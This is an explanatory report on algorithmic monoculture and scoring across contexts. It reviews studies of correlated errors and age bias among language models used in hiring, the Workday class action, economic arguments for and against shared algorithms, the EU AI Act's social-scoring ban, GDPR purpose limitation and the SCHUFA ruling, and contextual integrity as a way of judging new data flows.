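On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse a wider class action that could cover millions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. It adds that there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and would not give an opinion on causation.

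Workday's most interesting argument is that, in the plaintiffs' own statements, applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Those outcomes could look the same even if the features greatly reduced older applicants' chances, because most applications fail anyway and people who join a lawsuit are likely to describe their failures. For example, a feature that raised the rejection rate for older applicants from 90% to 95% would halve their chances, but nearly all of their applications would still end in rejection or silence. Measuring such an effect would require the applicant records that the plaintiffs have been unable to get from Workday. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

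## Language models trained on the same data

The employers in the pymetrics study all bought from one vendor. Deciders who choose different vendors may still get similar systems, because developers often train on the same public data or adapt the same large general-purpose model, called a base model, to particular tasks. These systems could then make the same mistakes about the same people. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from laboratory tests, not real decisions.

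### The component-sharing hypothesis

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed that if deciders' systems share components, such as training data or a base model, more people will fail everywhere. They called this the component-sharing hypothesis. To test it, they measured outcome homogenization by comparing the share of people whom every system fails with the share expected if the systems failed people independently:

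H = (share of people whom all the systems fail) ÷ (the systems' failure rates multiplied together)

An H of 1 means that shared failures are as common as they would be by chance. H would be about 3 for the people who applied to four positions in the later pymetrics study by Bommasani and colleagues.

H is hard to interpret without the failure rates. If two systems each fail 10% of people, and always the same people, H is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. If each fails 40%, again always the same people, H is only 2.5. A high H can therefore describe a problem that affects few people. In the 2022 experiments, any wrong prediction counted as a failure, even one that would help the person, such as classifying a bad credit risk as a good one.

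The tests of shared data used records of 1,000 German loans and a US census survey of 3.6 million people. Separate models used the survey to predict whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. All the models learned from the same people in one arrangement, and each learned from different people drawn at random from the same source in the other.

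Training on the same people generally raised H but barely changed the models' error rates, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. There were exceptions, partly because few people fail every test and small random changes in training can alter which people do. The difference in H also narrowed as the training sets grew, since large random samples from one source resemble each other. H was consistently higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1, so an audit that compared only racial groups would have found little.

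Of these tests, adapting one base model to different tasks most closely resembles a judgment crossing between domains, and the results were mixed. One experiment used CLIP, an image model, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models trained from scratch failed on the same photographs most often, though Bommasani and colleagues had expected more shared failures among the models that used CLIP. They suggest that the models trained from scratch had learned the quirks of one photograph collection, while CLIP had already learned from a much wider range of images.

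In a second experiment, the researchers adapted the language model RoBERTa to classify texts including film reviews, news articles and hate speech. As the hypothesis predicts, shared failures were most common when they left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a final layer on top of it. But a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged produced about as many shared failures as one that adjusted all of them, so how much two systems have in common is evidently a poor guide to how often they fail together.

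Neither experiment resembles a lender and an employer judging the same person. Detecting earrings is not judging someone's prospects, and the text tasks had no people in common, so the researchers could compare only texts about men with texts about women. The census tests did cover the same people in three areas of life, but every model learned from the same survey. These tests give some reason to expect shared data to spread errors between domains, but the evidence that a shared base model does so is much weaker.

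### Correlated errors in language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. Accurate models agree on right answers, so the researchers took multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

| Set of questions | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, if random | Same wrong answer, observed |
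|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Models agreed more often when they had the same developer or the same architecture. But accurate models also shared more errors than weak ones did, even when their developers and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had publicly described a connection. Kim and colleagues could not inspect most of the training data, so they could not tell how much of the agreement came from shared data.

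They also had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairs themselves. They counted any difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. This figure is probably too high, because if the human rater misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly would appear to make the same error.

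In a simulation, employers with the same vacancy each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used one model, 75% would get none. With 20 different models, the figure was about 20%, far lower than with one model but still far higher than with independent choices. The simulation did not consider whether applicants were suitable for the job, so some of those without an interview may have been unsuitable.

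The results looked different when the number of jobs was fixed. Kim and colleagues simulated 60 applicants competing for 30 jobs, so half of them got work whichever models the employers used. When all employers used the same model, successful applicants tended to get jobs they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could choose. Sending more applications also helped less. An applicant who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find work as one who sent only one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

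### Shared errors or difficult questions

Models can also agree because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose two unrelated models each answer 90% of easy questions correctly and 30% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each gets 40% of the test wrong, so multiplying their error rates gives an expected 16% of questions that both get wrong. The actual share is 25%, because most of their mistakes fall on the hard half. Real differences in skill among the pymetrics applicants could have produced repeated rejections in the same way.

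*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-examined both sets of questions, adjusting for how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong answer was. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.

This correction can also hide shared errors. Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model had learned the same falsehood, the method would treat the question as hard. They showed the problem with 57 models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Forty used the same technique but looked unrelated until the analysis included models of other kinds. In the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues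 took this as evidence of some monoculture, but they could not tell whether there was any in the HELM data.

An applicant whose CV every model misreads gets no interviews, and the remedy depends on why they misread it. If the models learned the same mistake from the same data, a developer could train on other data. If the CV is ambiguous, having a recruiter phone the applicant would help more.

### Ten models and the same applicants

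*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examines when such agreement arises during training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then "post-train" it to follow instructions and give useful answers. Bone and colleagues tested ten models from ten developers, including Google, Alibaba and Mistral, before and after post-training.

Each test described a vacancy and two candidates, and the model chose one to interview. The 760 tests covered 76 occupations that usually require a degree. In each test, the researchers wrote eight versions of one candidate, varying the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman and the graduation date to suggest an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. Each model judged every version 20 times. A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time.

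| Candidates excluded | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded demographic group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded demographic group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

If ten models each rejected half the candidates independently, at least nine of them would reject the same candidate about 1% of the time. Much of the increase in agreement after post-training probably came from the models getting better at matching candidates to jobs. Skills, degrees and past job titles explained 16.5% of the variation in their choices, up from 9.3%. The average correlation between two models' choices, leaving demographic differences aside, rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09.

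Bias against older candidates was the clearest exception. Post-training lowered their chance of an interview by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger candidates, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. Afterwards, the models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. The models tended to favour Black and female candidates, but post-training did not change those preferences consistently.

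The overall figure of 17.3% is a poor estimate of how many people would fail at ten real employers. All ten models compared a candidate with the same rival, so anyone who happened to face a much stronger rival would lose nearly every time, whereas real employers have different applicants. The comparison between age groups is more reliable, because the same candidate faced the same rival at both ages. How far it applies to current hiring software is uncertain, since the models were fairly small and read short profiles instead of full résumés.

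Job applicants may find it harder to avoid a bias that most models share than one that varies between employers. Bommasani and colleagues cite a finding by Kline, Rose and Walters that 21% of companies accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who meets a biased employer in such a market has a reasonable chance of finding a fairer one. An older applicant would have fewer alternatives if most employers used models that gave lower scores for an early graduation date.

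This evidence, the pymetrics records and the résumé tests by Kim and colleagues all concern only hiring. Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice questions cover many subjects, but they test knowledge rather than judgments about people. Only the 2022 experiments compared different kinds of predictions, and none of these studies followed a person from a job application to a loan or an insurance quote. There is fairly good evidence that separately built models can reject the same job applicants, but very little about whether those people would also be rejected in other areas of life.

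### Named people

Chatbots may also learn about particular people from the web. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, suspected in 2024 that several chatbots described him unfavourably because of what had appeared online about his reporting on one of them. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested a narrower question, whether three commercial models would apply what they knew about 995 public figures to texts about people with the same names. When a short text contradicted the facts about the celebrity, no model substituted the celebrity's details. When the text gave no occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's 17% of the time, despite instructions to use only the text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did. In another test, the models rated applicants' suitability for leadership from notes that mentioned only hobbies. A famous name raised the score by 0.28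 points out of ten with Gemini and by 0.22 with Luna, though Luna's result was less certain. It made no difference with Claude. All three models recognised nearly every celebrity but used that knowledge differently, and hiding the name removed its influence. The experiment did not test whether a false or hostile web page about someone would affect how several chatbots described them.

### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

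Shared errors can hurt employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate shared algorithm and still end up with worse staff than if both had kept their own recruiters.

Suppose Ana would earn an employer $200,000 a year, Ben $100,000 and Cal nothing. Two firms, X and Y, each want to hire one of them. Chance decides which firm goes first, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A recruiter ranks Ana first 57% of the time, Ben 29% and Cal 14%, while the algorithm does so 59%, 28% and 13% of the time. Each additional pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by 2 for a recruiter and by 2.15 for the algorithm. The firms' recruiters make independent mistakes, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same list.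 The table gives each firm's average earnings from its new employee.

| | Y uses its recruiter | Y uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| X uses its recruiter | X $124,100, Y $124,100 | X $123,000, Y $127,200 |
| X uses the algorithm | X $127,200, Y $123,000 | X $123,300, Y $123,300 |

Firms X and Y each earn more with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then earns $800 less than if both had kept their recruiters. When both hire from one list, a bad ranking affects both choices, whereas with separate recruiters the second firm assesses the remaining candidates independently. Neither firm hires Ana 12.9% of the time with the shared algorithm, compared with 11.6% with separate recruiters.

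The loss is less than 1%, and it occurs only because the algorithm is not much better than the recruiters. If the algorithm put Ana first 61% of the time, both firms would gain by using it. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example with three candidates in which the loss is about 4%, and one with three firms in which the average value of a new employee falls only from 0.552 to 0.551.

The proof relies on two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions always hold in the ranking model used for Ana, Ben and Cal, but not in every plausible model. In one standard alternative, it makes no difference whether firms share one ranking or use separate, equally accurate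 ones. In another case, with 15 candidates, a firm does better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

The simulations by Kim and colleagues partly support the theory. Among the arrangements that used language models, employers were least successful at hiring the best-rated applicants when they all relied on one randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the newest models from different companies. The errors of these models were more alike than those of a random selection of models, but each model was more accurate, so better accuracy can outweigh a loss of diversity.

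### The case for monoculture

Manish Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden later defended monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). They find most of the main objections to it unconvincing, at least in hiring.

Hedden and Raghavan dispute critics' common assumption that if all employers use one algorithm, a person rejected by one will be rejected by the rest. They reply that employers still have to fill their vacancies. Once the top-ranked applicant has taken a job at one firm, the second-ranked applicant will be first at the next. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without work under any system. Using different algorithms changes who those ten are, but there is no reason to expect it to create more jobs.

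Critics also fear that relying on one biased algorithm could shut out an entire racial or other social group, whereas 90 separate algorithms would be less likely to all share the bias. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a candidate ranked second by every firm still gets no job if each firm hires a different first choice. Separate algorithms could therefore exclude a group even if none was strongly biased against it. But using only one algorithm would be riskier if every available algorithm would put some group at the bottom. Bone and colleagues' results on age suggest a third possibility, that models from different developers share a milder bias, so switching between them offers little protection.

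Another objection is that a fixed ranking leaves some applicants with no chance at all. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to a sports season, in which a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the start. They also doubt that fairness requires giving less qualified applicants some chance of getting a job. Their argument is strongest when the ranking reflects real differences in merit. It barely applies to a well-qualified person whom the algorithm underrates, because that person loses to someone less able.

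Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether monoculture leaves the same people unemployed year after year. They argue that any good algorithm would respond to recent work and new qualifications, and that separate algorithms can also keep excluding the same person. This is reasonable for traits that people can change, but a graduation date stays the same, and pymetrics made applicants wait months to replay its games.

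Firms that share one algorithm can lose information about candidates. In simulations, firms with independent estimates of 1,000 candidates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. Firms did better still when they shared the average of all their estimates, so a single algorithm could in principle outperform many. But to build it, each firm would have to pass on what it had learned about every applicant, which would create a new flow of judgments between employers.

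Mistakes in a shared system may also go untested. If a good candidate gets a few poor results early on, everyone who relies on the same record may stop considering them. With separate records, some employers would probably keep considering them. Hedden and Raghavan think this may be the most compelling objection to monoculture. They add that many platforms deliberately try out uncertain options, and that employers in a competitive market have to hire some candidates from further down the list.

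Hedden and Raghavan's argument about a fixed number of places works well for jobs, and they think it roughly applies to university admissions and lending. It does not apply to many other judgments people face. If every payment company closes the same man's account because of a false fraud alert, nobody else gains an account. An airline that turns away a wrongly flagged passenger does not need to find a replacement. Hedden and Raghavan recognise this limit, giving the example of film awards that could all go to one actor, and leave medicine and criminal justice for later work.

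### The case for plural routes

Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, care less about how many people succeed than about how many ways there are to succeed. They borrow an example of a society in which only warriors live well and one test at age 16 decides who becomes one. Even if the test were accurate and every child had the same training, someone with a gift for music or mathematics would have nowhere to use it.

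Following the legal theorist Joseph Fishkin, they call such a test a bottleneck. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls them. Its legitimacy depends on whether there is a good reason for it. They argue that a severe bottleneck can justify intervention even when it is legitimate, and that reducing severity should usually come first.

They distinguish five things that could vary in a system of automated decisions: the components of the algorithms, the criteria, the decision-making processes, the deciders, and the opportunities that different kinds of people can reach. Only variety in opportunities is essential, because the other four matter only if they help to produce it. One algorithm could be enough if, for example, it excluded a different 1% of people each year. The résumé simulation supports their distinction. Twenty employers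 with 20 different models had plenty of variety in components, but about a fifth of applicants still got no interview.

Jain and colleagues give too little weight to legitimacy in some cases. A bar exam is a severe bottleneck for would-be lawyers, but clients have good reason to want lawyers who have passed it. An easier second route would open the profession to more people but might also leave some clients with worse advice. The case for another route is much stronger when a test poorly predicts how well people will do the work, or when people cannot correct its mistakes.

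Their account also explains why a judgment can do more damage when decision-makers in several domains rely on it. A hiring score that every bank in a city uses can keep someone from getting a banking job there. If landlords and insurers used the same score, a single error could also keep that person from renting a flat or getting affordable insurance, even if each decision-maker gave the score only modest weight.

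## The European ban on scoring across unrelated contexts

The European Union bans some AI systems that rate people in one part of life so that they can be treated worse in another. This practice is known as social scoring, and the ban is in Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban applies to private companies as well as governments. It took effect on 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

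### The conditions

The ban applies when someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system and all of the following are true:

1. The system evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time".
2. It uses their social behaviour, or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
3. The resulting score leads to worse treatment for a person or group.
4. The treatment happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour.

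Either kind of treatment satisfies the fourth condition. Suppose a city library used an AI system to score borrowers and barred people for life over two late books. The data and the penalty would both concern the library, but the penalty would be disproportionate, so the European ban could still apply.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret most of these conditions broadly. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They set no minimum period, but a single rating from one setting generally does not count. They count paying debts, volunteering and obeying traffic rules as social behaviour, and income, address, health and type of car as personal characteristics, so nearly every score about a person meets the second condition.

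The ban can apply even if the worse treatment causes no measurable harm. Singling someone out for an extra fraud check can be enough, and so can rewarding other people. The ban can also apply when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it, or when staff take part in the decision, as long as the AI system's output plays a "sufficiently important role".

### When contexts are unrelated

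The Act does not define an unrelated context. The European Commission looks for an "apparent connection" between the data and the purpose of the evaluation. It also considers what people would reasonably expect and whether other laws specify which data are relevant. Four of its examples apply these criteria to fraud checks and insurance.

| System | Data | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| A welfare agency predicts benefit fraud | A spouse's nationality, behaviour on social platforms, performance at work | Prohibited |
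| A company checks customers for financial fraud | Their transactions and other objectively relevant records | Permitted, if the consequences are proportionate |
| A life insurer sets premiums | Spending data from a bank | Prohibited |
| A car insurer prices policies by how people drive | Speeding and other unsafe driving, recorded by a device | Permitted, if the increase is proportionate |

In these examples, the relevance of the data seems to matter more than where they came from. The Commission would also let authorities use records of people's behaviour in refugee camps to decide on resettlement or employment, because it considers the records relevant. On a literal reading of the Act, a refugee camp and a workplace might well be unrelated contexts.

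It is less clear what makes data relevant. The life insurer presumably wanted the bank data because spending patterns helped it predict claims, yet the Commission calls the data unrelated. A statistical correlation is therefore probably not enough. The connection may have to make sense to an ordinary customer, like the one between speeding and crashes.

### Scores outside the ban

According to the Act's introduction, the ban should not affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose. It therefore does not cover ordinary credit scoring if lenders use income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and follow consumer credit law. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive forbids lenders to use information from social networks, or sensitive data such as health records, to assess whether someone can repay.

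The ban usually does not cover scores for companies either, unless a score combines scores of individual people and directly affects them. It also does not usually cover an average of customers' ratings of a driver or a host, unless an AI system combines the average with other data to evaluate the person in a way that meets all the ban's conditions.

A scoring system can fall under the ban even if it is called a credit score. For example, the European Commission says a private credit agency would violate the ban if its AI system used unrelated personal characteristics to decide who gets a housing loan. If a regulator investigates, the companies that supply and use the system must show that the data are related to the decision and that any worse treatment is justified.

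### An insurer that buys a trust score

Suppose an online marketplace uses a learned model to give each member a trust score from 0 to 100, based on two years of late deliveries, refund disputes and rude messages. A home insurer buys the scores and charges members who score below 40 an extra 30%.

| Condition | In this example | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | A learned model produces the score | A simple average of star ratings would probably fall outside |
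| Period of time | Two years of records | A rating from one sale would probably fall outside |
| Behaviour or characteristics | How members treat each other | Very little |
| Worse treatment because of the score | A 30% higher premium | The score might have too little influence on the price |

A regulator could answer most of these questions from the two companies' records. It would need judgment to decide how much influence is too little, and even more to decide whether selling second-hand goods and insuring a home are related contexts.

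The marketplace's score combines refund disputes with late deliveries and rude messages, which have no apparent connection with burglaries or burst pipes. The insurer cannot separate them, so a member with a score of 35 might be a fraudster or might be honest but bad-tempered. If the marketplace passed on only confirmed cases of refund fraud, the insurer could reasonably argue that people who invent refund disputes also exaggerate insurance claims.

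Even if the contexts were related, the price increase could be disproportionate. Suppose members with low scores cost the insurer €230 a year in claims, and everyone else costs €200. If premiums follow expected claims, this would support an increase of 15%, not 30%. A regulator might object even to 15%, because the Act compares the treatment with the person's behaviour and its gravity. The Commission's driving example also refers to the risk of an accident. Speeding is both serious and risky, but rude messages might predict higher claims without being serious enough to justify a higher premium.

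The ban would probably apply to this arrangement, but probably not if the insurer bought only confirmed cases of fraud and used them to decide which claims to check more closely.

### Purpose limitation and the compatibility test

The marketplace would also have to justify the sale under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects personal data whether or not anyone uses AI. Its purpose limitation rule requires organisations to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use the data later in ways incompatible with those purposes. California relied on a similar rule against General Motors.

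An organisation that wants to reuse data for a new purpose, without consent or a law that authorises it, has to apply a compatibility test. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five things to consider:

- how closely the old and new purposes are connected;
- the circumstances in which the organisation collected the data, including its relationship with the person;
- how sensitive the data are;
- what the new use could mean for the person;
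- any safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The marketplace would probably fail this test. It collected the records to handle sales, its members would not expect a home insurer to see them, and the new use costs some members money. Replacing names with codes would not help much, because the insurer has to know whose premium to raise.

*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, finds a clear link between purpose limitation and the ban on using scores in unrelated contexts. Under purpose limitation, members could agree to let the marketplace share their records for a new purpose, but the social scoring ban has no exception for consent. This matters when refusing consent is expensive, as it can be for drivers whose insurers charge more to anyone who keeps their data private.

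Purpose limitation applies whether or not a system uses AI. The Dutch tax administration kept a register of fraud signals, known as the FSV, with information from its own systems, other public authorities and third parties. The Dutch data protection authority found the register unlawful because it had no legal basis and its purpose was too poorly defined. But purpose limitation restrains companies more than legislatures, which can authorise a new use by passing a law that is necessary and proportionate.

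### The SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR also gives people the right, under Article 22, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It was unclear whether this covered a company that calculates a score but leaves the decision to someone else.

That question came up after a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, had given the lender negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

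The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court. The German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) holds that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan if the score was too low.

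The judges wanted to close a gap in people's rights. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand a full explanation from SCHUFA, because legally SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank could not give her one either, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

Under the ruling, an agency may produce such a score only if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the right to have a human step in and to contest the result. The CJEU later held in Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are also entitled to meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind their score, as FPF explains. These rights cover the calculation, whereas US consumer reporting law mainly helps people see and dispute the facts in their file.

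The ruling is less helpful when a score has only a moderate influence. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks behaved. An employer that let a credit score count for 30 points out of 100 might not draw strongly on it. The judgment does not address what happens when many organisations each give the same score modest weight.

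### Enforcement and amendments up to late 2026

National regulators have had the power to enforce the social scoring ban since 2 August 2025. As of early December 2026, none appears to have announced a penalty under it, and no court appears to have interpreted it. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, has finished its first inspections of prohibited AI practices, including some in telemarketing (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). PPC Land reports that the EU's AI Office handles only certain systems, so someone who wants to complain about a score will usually have to go to a national authority.

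The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It left the social scoring ban in place. It also added bans, effective 2 December, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

For scoring, the more important change was a delay to the rules on high-risk AI systems, which include systems for credit scoring, hiring, public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. The rules give suppliers and users of these systems duties on matters such as data quality, transparency and human oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that these duties will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Until then, a credit score that is outside the ban will be subject only to the GDPR and other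 existing laws.

From that date, some organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. The Commission has published a method for EU-funded researchers that could serve as a model. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels and does not average across rights. Minor effects on other rights therefore could not obscure a serious effect on privacy.

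The GDPR has not changed yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, strongly opposed. One would have moved Article 22 away from its present form, a prohibition with limited exceptions. Others would have broadened the definition of scientific research and treated reusing data for research as compatible with the original purpose without the usual test. EDRi feared that companies could use these changes to develop commercial AI with data collected for other purposes.

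According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to drop from an early draft the changes to Article 22's structure and the broader definition of research. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

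The Council's text would make it easier to use personal data for AI. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that companies could generally claim a "legitimate interest" in such use, even for chats and social media posts from decades ago. The Council did mention people's existing right to object, but noyb thinks this adds nothing of substance. Under the CJEU's present approach, companies with a legal basis must still respect purpose limitation, so noyb may overstate how free they would be. Still, the change could make it easier to train a scoring model on records that people created for a different reason.

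### Whether the ban is too vague or too narrow

The Commission's guidelines repeatedly call for a "case-by-case assessment", so two regulators could reasonably disagree about whether the contexts in the marketplace's trust score are related. PPC Land reports that national authorities have also taken varying approaches to implementing the Act. Since the fines are large, a cautious company might abandon a useful fraud check if it could not be sure the check was legal.

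A precise list of forbidden data would be more predictable but easier to evade. If the Act banned only the use of social media posts, for example, an insurer could buy a score from a company that had already analysed them. The Consumer Credit Directive deals with this fairly well by combining a general relevance requirement with a flat ban on information from social networks. Lawmakers could do the same in other industries they understand well. The Commission could also remove much of the uncertainty by stating whether a statistical correlation is enough to make data relevant.

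The objection that the ban is too narrow is stronger. The ban covers only AI systems, so it probably wouldn't apply to a European copy of China's court blacklist, which uses simple list matching to keep debtors off planes. It also doesn't cover fraud detection that uses relevant data, and the high-risk rules for credit scoring exempt systems that detect financial fraud. Home and car insurance are not on the high-risk list either. The AI Act may therefore offer little help to a customer whom a fraud model wrongly flags.

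One reply is that the ban was meant to work alongside other laws. FPF stresses that scores the ban doesn't cover must still comply with laws on data protection, discrimination and consumer rights. A much wider ban could also stop companies from sharing evidence about stolen cards.

This reply works better for private companies than for governments. If a parliament created a travel blacklist for debtors by law, the list would involve no AI and would have a legal basis for reusing court records. Opponents would have to rely mainly on fundamental rights. Such a challenge can succeed. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that combined records from different agencies to look for fraud, because the law behind it did not adequately protect people's private lives.

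## Contextual integrity as a rule for decision systems

The AI Act bans some scores that cross between unrelated contexts, but it has no test for whether two contexts are related. Contextual integrity includes a procedure for judging new flows of information, and a bank or government agency could follow it before building a system. Unlike the Act's ban, the procedure works the same way for a learned model and a plain list of names.

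### How to judge a new flow

The procedure that Nissenbaum describes has roughly five steps:

1. Describe the flow with the five parameters.
2. Compare it with the established norms of the context. A departure counts against the new flow but does not settle the matter.
3. Work out who gains and who loses.
4. Consider ethical and political values, such as fairness, autonomy and freedom of speech.
5. Ask whether the flow helps or hinders the purposes of the context.

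The last step makes this more than an ordinary weighing of interests, and it can go against the person the data describe. For example, a patient may want to keep an infection secret, but medicine also aims to protect other people's health, so a doctor may have good reason to tell public health officials. An analyst can also recommend changing one parameter, such as by limiting the recipients, instead of accepting or banning the whole flow.

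Nissenbaum originally expected analysts to compare a new practice with an older one. By 2019 she had accepted that many data practices have no close precedent, and that in those cases an analyst can evaluate an information flow directly after describing it.

### A lender that wants a trust score

Suppose a bank wants to buy trust scores from an online marketplace and use them to decide on personal loans. The marketplace calculates each score from a buyer's late payments, refund disputes and rude messages. The subject is the loan applicant, the sender is the marketplace, the recipient is the bank, and the information type is the score. The transmission principle is a sale, which the applicant permits by ticking a box on the loan form.

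Borrowers expect a bank to look at their income, debts and repayment record, but not to learn about their disputes with sellers. Sending the bank information about those disputes therefore departs from existing norms in both who sends the information and what kind it is, and the bank has to show that the change is an improvement.

To see who gains and who loses, suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants, earns $500 on each repaid loan, and loses $5,000 on each default. It now refuses the 1,000 applicants who have no credit history, because 10% of them would default, and lends to the other 9,000. The score could change decisions in both groups.

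| | No credit history | Acceptable credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the score | 600 people get loans | 300 people lose loans |
| Would repay | 570 | 270 |
| Would default | 30 | 30 |
| Bank's gain | $135,000 | $15,000 |

With the score, the bank lends to 570 reliable borrowers with no credit history who could not get loans before. It also turns down 270 people with a credit history who would have received loans without the score and repaid them, and it gains only about $56 for each of them. The bank would profit from using the score on either group, so it has no financial reason to separate the two uses.

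The purposes of the two contexts do give a reason. Lending exists to provide credit to people who can repay it, and the first use serves that purpose well. But the marketplace has purposes too, and if buyers learn that lenders can reject them because of a refund dispute, some will stop reporting faulty goods, and dishonest sellers will find it easier to stay in business.

A narrower flow would avoid most of this harm. The bank could request only a record of on-time payments, and only for applicants who have no credit history and want the record considered. It would have to measure defaults again, since the figures above depend on the full score. Applicants would still face some pressure to share their records, because once most people without a credit history do so, the bank may become suspicious of those who don't.

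The procedure helped show which part of the proposal was worth keeping, but it did not provide the default rates and could not determine how many new loans would justify one wrongful refusal.

### Existing norms and disputed contexts

Critics object that the theory favours whatever people already do. Nissenbaum agrees that it starts by favouring established norms, because they often represent a settled compromise between different interests. She concedes that this may be naive, since powerful people can establish norms that suit them, but answers that the theory's later steps allow an analyst to reject an old norm as well as a new practice.

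The presumption is reasonable for decisions about people, because an applicant usually cannot object before a new flow begins, and the institution that wants the data is better able to test that flow. The presumption should not exempt old practices from examination. Employers were checking credit reports long before any state restricted the practice, and an analyst should apply the same steps to those checks as to a trust score.

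It can also be hard to tell whether people accept a practice as a norm or are resigned to it. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises a study in which Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 high school students about educational software. Most were comfortable with the collection of academic data, but about half felt uneasy about tools that tracked their devices or behaviour. Since students often have to use the software, some of their acceptance may have been compliance. A survey of people who urgently need a loan would have the same problem.

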